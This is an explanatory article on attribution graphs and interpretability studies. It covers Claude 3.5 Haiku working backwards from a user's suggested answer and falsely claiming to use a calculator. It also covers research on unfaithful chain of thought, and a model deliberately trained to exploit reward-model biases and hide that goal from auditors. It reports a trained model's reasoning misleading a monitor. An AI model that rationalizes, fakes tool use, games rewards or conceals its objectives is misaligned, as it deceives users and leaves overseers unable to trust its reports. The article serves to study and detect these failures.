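# Attribution graphs as evidence of hidden goals and motivated reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

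## What is an attribution graph, and how is it checked?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model takes to produce one particular piece of output. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name, such as Texas or capital cities. Its edges show how strongly each feature strengthened or weakened other features and, finally, the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computation inside a neural network in human terms.

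Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the technique on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and develops it largely on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

Part of the motive was that a model's own text can be a poor guide to how it works. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before or along with the answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer, and unfaithful otherwise. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes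 the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Claude's description is an explanation after the fact and not a chain of thought, but it also fails to reflect the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether graphs could expose more worrying mismatches. Two of their case studies test this, one on written reasoning that leads to an answer the user had suggested, and the other on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal.

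### From neurons to features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token position with large collections of artificial neurons. Its attention layers move information from one position to another. Both kinds of layer read from a vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their results to it.

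Knowing that a particular neuron was active reveals little, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason for polysemanticity is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues get round this by training a second network, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers out of sparse features. Each feature belongs to one layer. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. An encoder matrix reads it and yields the activations of that layer's features:

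$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold, and otherwise lets the input through unchanged, so most features are silent most of the time. Each feature then has a separate set of decoder weights for its own layer and for every later one. The CLT's estimate of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up the contributions of all features at that layer or before it:

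$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to use fewer features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the penalty levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

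The CLT lets features write to later layers because models often amplify the same information at one layer after another. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes graphs far easier to read, but their causal structure may differ from the model's own.

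The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, about 235 of which are active on an average token. It is an imperfect copy; Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

### A replacement model that is exact for one prompt

Replacing the outputs of the real MLP layers with the CLT's outputs gives what the two papers call a replacement model. When run by itself, it drifts from the original model because small errors at early layers feed into later ones. The best replacement for the 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

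For any single prompt, the researchers can correct the replacement model's errors. They run the original model on the prompt, measure how far the CLT's output falls short of the true output at every layer and token position, and add the difference back as an error term. They also record the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the normalization denominators, which the model divides by to rescale its activity, and hold both fixed. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they appear in the graph as separate nodes, so a reader can see how much of the computation remains unexplained.

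The error terms guarantee exact agreement here, so the agreement doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it further away.

In the original model, turning up one feature could change the attention patterns, which could change everything downstream in ways that no single number captures. With the patterns frozen, an attention layer only copies information from place to place through fixed matrices, scaled by fixed amounts. The CLT's features replace the MLP layers, which were the other big source of nonlinearity, so only fixed linear steps remain between one feature and the next. Doubling the first feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to the second. However, because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't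 explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

### What an edge measures

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every linear path from the source's decoders to the target's encoder, either directly along the residual stream or through attention. The edges entering a target sum to its input before the threshold, $h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$.

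Here is a small case with invented numbers. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives four edges. A "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5. A "state" feature has activation 2 and weight 0.3. A feature for some other place has activation 1 and weight −0.4, and an error node adds 0.3. Then

$$h = (4 \times 0.5) + (2 \times 0.3) + (1 \times -0.4) + 0.3 = 2.5$$

which clears the threshold, so "Texas" is active at 2.5, and most of that comes from "Dallas". Now force "Dallas" to minus twice its usual value, −8. Its edge becomes −4.0, the total falls to −3.5, and "Texas" goes silent.

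*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that these edge values are exact rather than estimated, given the frozen attention patterns and denominators. The core logic predates the Anthropic papers, since *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already traced circuits through ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to cross-layer transcoders and added the error nodes.

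### Cutting the graph down to size

A full graph contains the output token, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and every active feature. A feature that is active on two tokens counts as two nodes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), for example, represents each feature node as a triple of layer, token position and feature index. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

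So the researchers prune. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $M$. The strength of all two-step paths is then $M^2$, of all three-step paths $M^3$, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes that together carry roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, then removing most of the edges. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in about five hundred. Ameisen and colleagues say the 80 percent threshold is arbitrary, and it sacrifices some completeness for a smaller graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score (the share of influence on the graph's important nodes that features account for) of 0.70. A looser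 setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

The remaining graph is still too large to take in, and many of its features are near-duplicates. In another acronym prompt, three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, though only its first letter mattered. Researchers use their judgment to merge such features by hand into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagrams. The grouping depends on what role the features play in that prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could do it well enough. *ADAG* (2026) has since described a pipeline that clusters features and writes descriptions of the clusters automatically. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) produces useful labels for many graphs, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

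### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To introduce the method, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model assigned a probability of 98 percent to "Austin" as the next word. A person would need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might take both steps, or it might have memorized the phrase.

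The researchers first grouped the active features into supernodes. Some features were active on the word "capital" or its equivalents in other languages. Others concerned different aspects of Texas. A third group, labeled "say a capital", raised the probability of outputting the name of a capital. The right group for a feature was not always obvious. One feature was active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it under "say Austin" because its main effect in this prompt was to promote the token "Austin".

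In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, with some help from "state" features. In parallel, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features. Another edge runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that is closer to plain association.

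### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers intervene in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself to test whether it works the same way. In an inhibition experiment, they choose a supernode, set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, continue running the model, and measure how the other supernodes and the output change. They fix the labels and groupings beforehand, so they cannot adjust them to fit the result.

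The researchers set the features to a negative multiple of their original values because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest still works when they are switched off. A CLT feature also writes to many layers, and adding the change at each one in turn could count its effect twice. The researchers therefore compute the altered MLP outputs once, clamp them up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers respond freely.

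*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports results that fit the graph for the Dallas prompt. When the researchers set the "Dallas" features to minus twice their normal value, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell to zero, while every other group stayed at 88 percent or more of its usual level. The model then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34 percent probability and Sacramento at 33 percent. Inhibiting "say a capital" instead made the state itself, "Texas", the most likely completion, at 76 percent.

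Inhibition alone leaves a doubt, because damaging almost any important part of a model will spoil its answer somehow. A swap makes a sharper prediction. The researchers ran a matching prompt about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and went back to the Dallas prompt. There they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the California ones in their place. If the model really looks up the capital of whatever state is represented at the middle step, it should now answer Sacramento, and it did, at 97 percent. Swaps with other places worked as well:

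| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the injection | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the middle step is real and that it carries the identity of the state. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, and its shortcut to "Austin" was still there, but "Austin" was no longer the top answer. The 8× rows are somewhat weaker evidence, since a push that strong takes the model further from its normal operation. Lindsey and colleagues note that the new place in these rows is not a US state, and suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

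In every case study, the graph is a hypothesis drawn from a stand-in for the model, and an inhibition experiment tests that hypothesis in the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A result in the predicted direction does not show that the graph captures the whole mechanism. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, because some effects on intermediate features follow automatically from how the experiment works.

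Hanna and Ameisen argue that a claim about what a model is planning needs causal evidence of this kind, because researchers can often read information out of a model's activity that the model never uses. They ran such tests on Qwen-3, a family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced outputs "an", and features for "accountant" are already active at that point. Zeroing such features made the correct article less likely on prompts that called for "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five often corrected it, while multiplying randomly chosen features as a control did not.

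## How did Claude work backwards from an answer the user suggested?

The Dallas prompt asked for a single word, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the graph. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out for three arithmetic problems matched the steps inside the model. They matched for only one of the three.

The first problem requires the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, Claude takes the square root of 64 to get the 8 in 0.8. The written step describes what the model did, so the reasoning is faithful.

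The other two problems require cos(23423), which Claude can't compute directly. In one, Claude says it is using a calculator and then states a value. It has no calculator, and the graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so the value looks like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth.

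In the last problem, the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gives the cosine as 0.8 and multiplies it by 5 to get 4, the user's answer. This is the case of motivated reasoning, in which the written steps lead to an answer fixed in advance.

### From 4 back to 0.8

The cosine of 23423 depends on the unit. In radians, 23423 is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568, and the cosine is about 0.755. In degrees, it is 65 full turns plus 23 degrees, and the cosine is about 0.921. Since 0.755 rounds to 0.8, someone reading only Claude's response could take the written step for a sound calculation with rough rounding.

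The graph points to a different origin. An honest calculation would find the cosine first and multiply it by 5 afterwards. Claude instead solves for the value that makes the multiplication come out at the user's answer:

$$5v = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The inputs to this step are "4" features, which come from the user's suggestion, and "5" features, which come from the 5 in the question and the words "Multiplying this by 5" in Claude's response. The "4" and "5" features, together with a "divide by 5" group, lead to features that the researchers labeled "4 / 5 → 0.8". Those lead to "say 8" features, which promote the digit Claude outputs.

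Inhibition experiments in the original model supported this explanation. Suppressing any group in the circuit reduced the activity of the groups downstream. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the user's suggested answer in both the cosine and square-root prompts. Like the swaps in the Dallas prompt, this tests for a particular new answer. If Claude starts from the hint, a hint of 3, for example, should produce a "cosine" of 0.6. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. On the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct final answer, despite some second-guessing.

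Anyone who can prompt the model could run this test and see that the cosine reasoning follows the hint. The graph also shows that the model gets there by dividing by 5, a step that appears nowhere in its written reasoning. The square-root result shows that a hint alone isn't enough to distort the reasoning. Claude may rely on the hint only when it can't do the calculation, but two problems are too few to establish that, and the graphs don't explain why the model attends to the hint at all.

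Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, which made their task easier than auditing a model without any idea of what might be wrong.

Another weakness of the calculator case is that it relies on finding no calculation in an incomplete graph. Claude might be doing something useful that the features miss. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it could use the fact that cosines are more often near 1 or −1 than near 0. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 percent of the time, though those values make up only a tenth of the possible range. Claude could therefore guess better than chance without evaluating cos(23423).

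### Rationalization without a hint

Written reasoning can misrepresent a model's computation in other ways too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, lists motivated reasoning as one of several failure modes. It also describes a model that wrongly calculates a hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. Most experiments on motivated reasoning rely on planted hints, so they don't show whether the problem arises in ordinary use.

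Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reverses the first, such as whether one film came out later than another. A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200 and correctly reasoned about hemispheres. Asked the reverse, it also answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In the response they print, it no longer reasoned about hemispheres and argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

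Inconsistency alone could be noise, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. They sampled ten answers to each question, and the model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type. Finally, the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

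| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended thinking | 0.04% |

The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the cosine study, amounts to roughly 359 pairs. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, did far better, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 came close to them without that training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got slightly worse with a much larger thinking budget, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer after thinking briefly.

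The lowest rates need some care because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the questions remain ambiguous despite their filtering, which is more than DeepSeek R1's rate of unfaithfulness. Haiku's rate is well above 2 percent.

Another possible explanation is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model could then reason honestly from wrong facts. This could account for many of the pairs, because a median of 52 percent of each model's unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. It can't account for the median of 18 percent in which the model cited the same facts but argued differently. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

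Their tests on competition mathematics produced a case closer to the false claim of using a calculator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for one value of $n$ and found that it failed. It then said that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every solution for $n \ge 2$. It had not done this examination, though its final answer was right.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Recent Claude models still sometimes switch to an answer hinted at in the prompt, though much less often when the hint is wrong.

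### Does the answer come before the reasoning?

In the cosine case the endpoint was in the prompt. For questions without a hint, a model would have to settle on an answer by itself before writing its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small open models on four kinds of two-way question. They took the model's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning, averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other:

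$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then used the direction $w$ to predict the model's answers to new questions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

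To test whether the models use this information, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $w$ to each model's activity while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. The reasoning changed along with the answer. Sometimes the model invented a premise. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player so that it could call a sentence about sport plausible. Other times the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

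This experiment tests causation, which most probing studies don't, and inventing a premise to reach a set conclusion is close to what Claude did with the cosine. However, the researchers pushed at every token of the response, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a commitment made beforehand. Models can also abandon such commitments. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push reversed many answers.

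Difficulty seems to matter in much larger models as well. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier recall questions, probes could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before another model could do so by reading the text. On harder science questions, both methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Reasoning written after an answer is settled may be superfluous without being bent to fit that answer. If the early answer is right, the written steps may be sound.

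In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They labeled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its own different answer. This in effect repeated the varied-hint test on thousands of questions. They then discarded every response that openly mentioned the hint and trained probes on the rest.

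Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted which cases would be motivated, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. These early probes separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the hint through the model's reasoning. In one illustrative case, with Qwen-3-8B, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99 percent accuracy at the start. In the middle, accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and near the end it rose to 95 percent. That would fit a model that returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probe could also easily identify the hinted option at the end when the model had not followed the hint, so finding it there is weak evidence that it influenced the answer. Mirtaheri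 and Belkin did not test whether the features behind their probes cause motivated reasoning. Their label is also based only on whether the hint changed the answer, and a model that switches to a correct hint may have found good reasons for it.

### Training a model into motivated reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had already been trained and could not say where its habit of working backwards came from. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately produced motivated reasoning with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. One rewarded complying with harmful requests, and each of the other four rewarded a preference for either safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. After training, they added a list of principles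 to the prompt calling for the opposite behavior.

Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly rationalized the violations in their reasoning. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). When one of the researchers rated 50 responses by hand, 46 of the ratings were within a point of Gemini's.

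In the four settings about preferences, the prompt asked the model to state the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages rationalization. Howe and Carroll also tried prompts that simply told the model to follow the principles, and motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once.

The reasoning also misled a monitor. The researchers asked an untrained copy of the same small model whether each response obeyed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it detected the violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, was misled this way in at most two of about 60 cases.

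Howe and Carroll argue that motivated reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are different problems. A model could reason in a biased way and write that reasoning down accurately, which would be motivated but faithful. Claude's cosine answer is both motivated and unfaithful, because Claude worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the value of a cosine. Its claim to have used a calculator is unfaithful but not motivated, since no target answer influenced the guess. So even among the three arithmetic cases, a detector for one problem could miss the other.

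### Is there a shared internal signature?

Lindsey and colleagues left open whether unfaithful reasoning has a mechanistic signature that holds across prompts. If it does, an automatic classifier could look for it without anyone having to study each graph by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues and Howe and Carroll mostly studied behavior, so their results bear more on how the problem arises than on this question. Mirtaheri and Belkin come closer to answering it. The signal their probes detect carries over to questions not seen in training, but all their examples involve planted hints.

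*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the wider question, and it counts against a single signature of unfaithful reasoning. The paper uses FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which people labeled 1,304 pieces of model reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. About 69 percent of the unfaithful ones led to wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the human label with an AUC of 0.696, at least as well as any of the algorithmic measures tested. A detector can therefore score well on this benchmark by detecting wrong answers.

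To get around this, Angdembay and colleagues examined right and wrong answers separately. Probes could detect unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and behind right answers in Qwen-2.5-7B, but they found no internal direction that worked for both kinds of answer. They also trained probes on two kinds of artificial examples. The first kind, reasoning that models wrote after being told to answer first, produced probes that did not work at all on the human-labeled cases. The second kind, cases where an unmentioned hint had changed the answer, produced probes that did work on wrong answers, but only for some models and data sources. The cosine problem is of this second kind, so it may have more in common with natural cases than its artificial setup suggests.

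Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to change the behavior instead of detecting it. They looked for directions in a model's activity that make the model more likely to mention a hint. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction derived from one kind of hint worked about as well on other kinds. On one set of questions, it raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint from 62 to 89 percent. Among responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before, so steering mainly affected whether it mentioned the hint. This suggests there may be a shared mechanism, but the effect was reliable in only one of three models, and a direction that makes a model mention a hint may not affect whether it reasons backwards from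 one.

A classifier might also do without a common direction and compare each piece of reasoning with the computation behind it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* builds such a detector from attribution graphs. It traces a small graph for each sentence of the reasoning and compresses each graph into a list of numbers. It then compares the pattern of links among these lists with the pattern among the model's representations of the sentences, and treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. The detector outperformed earlier methods on FaithCoT-Bench, but on that benchmark a wrong answer is already a strong sign of unfaithful reasoning. Scoring the detector separately on right and wrong answers would better test whether the graphs reveal unfaithfulness or just mistakes.

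## What did the graphs show in a model trained to hide its goal?

In the cosine problem, the answer Claude worked towards was in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose goal came from its training, and which had learned to conceal that goal when asked about it. Researchers call such a model a model organism because they deliberately give it a known flaw and then test detection methods on it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe how they made this one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

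### A goal built on a fictional study

Developers often train chat models using a reward model (RM). People rate responses, the RM learns to imitate their ratings, and the chat model learns to write responses that the RM scores highly. The imitation is imperfect, so if an RM gives high scores to something people dislike, the chat model may learn to do it. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that does whatever it believes RMs rate highly, even when it knows that users don't want it.

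The researchers began by inventing a University of Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models (RMs) across the industry. In the study, RMs prefer recipes that contain chocolate, favor a style of variable name that Python programmers avoid, and penalize advice to see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this fictional world, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. After training on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned an average probability of 90 percent to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the study, up from 42 percent, but it hardly acted on the biases.

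The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. They told it to maximize its RM score and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and scratchpad from the resulting conversations, removed any conversations where a held-out bias could have applied, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with an automated scorer that rewarded the model for exploiting any of the 47.

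At this stage, when asked why it used the odd variable names, the model cited reward model (RM) biases in 23 percent of its responses. One of the 47 biases was that RMs harshly penalize any such admission, so the scorer used in reinforcement learning did the same, and a quarter of the training prompts were attempts to get the model to admit its goal. After this training, the share of responses to new attempts that discussed RM biases fell from 39 to 3 percent.

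The table shows how often responses followed a bias when it could have applied. The starting rates are above zero because, for example, some ordinary recipes contain chocolate.

| Stage of training | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the fictional documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

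The last column is the main evidence for a general goal. The held-out biases include preferences for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself and for discussions of law that end by telling the user to call 9-1-1 about any crime they witness. Training a model to put chocolate in recipes shouldn't make either behavior more common, unless the model has learned to do what reward models are supposed to rate highly. When the researchers left out only the documents from training, the held-out rate rose just from 17 to 20 percent.

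The model also adopted new biases from its prompt. Marks and colleagues showed it several news articles, one of which reported a previously unmentioned bias, and asked about a different article. During training, the model became more likely to follow the new bias when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, mathematicians.

A manual check found that held-out behaviors had leaked into a few of the fine-tuning examples. Marks and colleagues therefore trained another version without supervised fine-tuning, and the rate of held-out behaviors still rose. Even in that version, reinforcement learning could have rewarded a held-out behavior that happened to appear alongside a trained one.

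Marks and colleagues define a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including settings absent from its training. This behavioral definition leaves open whether anything inside the model represents the objective.

### A feature that is active in every conversation

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new CLT with 10 million features on the finished model, using only pretraining-type text. That text included the fictional documents but none of the conversations in which the model had practiced exploiting biases. One feature of the new CLT represented the RM biases from the Oxford study. In pretraining text, it was active almost only where a document mentioned the study or its biases.

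The researchers then took 100 short questions and statements and presented each one twice, once laid out as a conversation between "Human" and "Assistant" and once as bare text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations. Among the bare texts it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, to which the held-out bias about poems applies. Five other features seemed related to RM biases, though the text that activated them most strongly was harder to interpret. Most followed the same pattern:

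| Feature | Active in conversations | Active in bare text |
|---|---|---|
| Main RM-bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature A | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature B | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature C | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature D | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature E | 100% | 3% |

This result is more informative because the CLT wasn't trained on conversations. The feature got its meaning from the documents alone, so its activity in conversations was a discovery. But features may be less reliable on text unlike the CLT's training data, which makes inhibition experiments in the model itself especially important here.

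### Poems, emergency calls and chocolate soup

The researchers traced three biased responses. In the first, a user asks for a one-line poem, and the model writes it and then adds a rhyme about the task that begins "And now". In the graph for the word "And", features for the conversation format and for AI activate the RM-bias features. The RM-bias features and poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding to a text that seems finished, and two of those groups promote "And now". Inhibiting the RM-bias features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 percent to about 12 percent.

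In the second example, a user asks for top law schools. The model lists five and then changes the subject. Of 50 continuations sampled from that point, 42 percent told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes and 56 percent encouraged the user to vote. The graph has the same shape as the one for the poem. RM-bias features combine with law features to promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way". They also promote features for reporting emergencies and for civic engagement. Inhibiting the RM-bias features reduced mentions of 9-1-1 to 6 percent and mentions of voting to zero.

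The same group of features contributed to a trained bias, encouraging people to vote, and a held-out bias, calling 9-1-1. One would expect this if both came from a general goal rather than separate habits.

In the third example, the model is asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and answers "Chocolate". The RM-bias features promote this answer only weakly, partly through features for baking ingredients. Stronger paths bypass the RM-bias features and run directly to "chocolate" from features for herbs and aromatics, which are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training on the chocolate bias had created a "hardwired" habit alongside the general mechanism.

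Pushing the RM-bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". This doesn't contradict the graph, because a negative value removes a feature's support for an answer and also pushes against that answer, so even a weak path can change the result. The experiment shows that the RM-bias features can influence the choice, but not that the model would have avoided chocolate without them.

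So a behavior can begin as a way to serve a goal and later continue largely without it. An auditor who found and removed the goal might still have a model that adds chocolate to soup. Whether a bias was trained or held out doesn't reliably predict whether it depends on the goal, because the voting bias was also trained, yet it disappeared completely when the researchers inhibited the RM-bias features.

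### Is the model always "thinking" about the biases?

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the Assistant. They mean that the RM-bias features are active in every conversation and, where a bias applies, help produce the biased response. They base the first claim on 100 prompts and the second on three.

Constant activity is weak evidence of a goal by itself, because many features are constantly active. Marks and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a relative of the CLT that breaks down a model's activity at one point into features without modeling how one layer's features produce the next. At the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats, 83 of the SAE's million features were active more than 90 percent of the time, and two of those 83 represented RM biases. Still, 83 features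 are few enough for an auditor to read through, which is why Lindsey and colleagues suggest checking the features tied to the conversation format.

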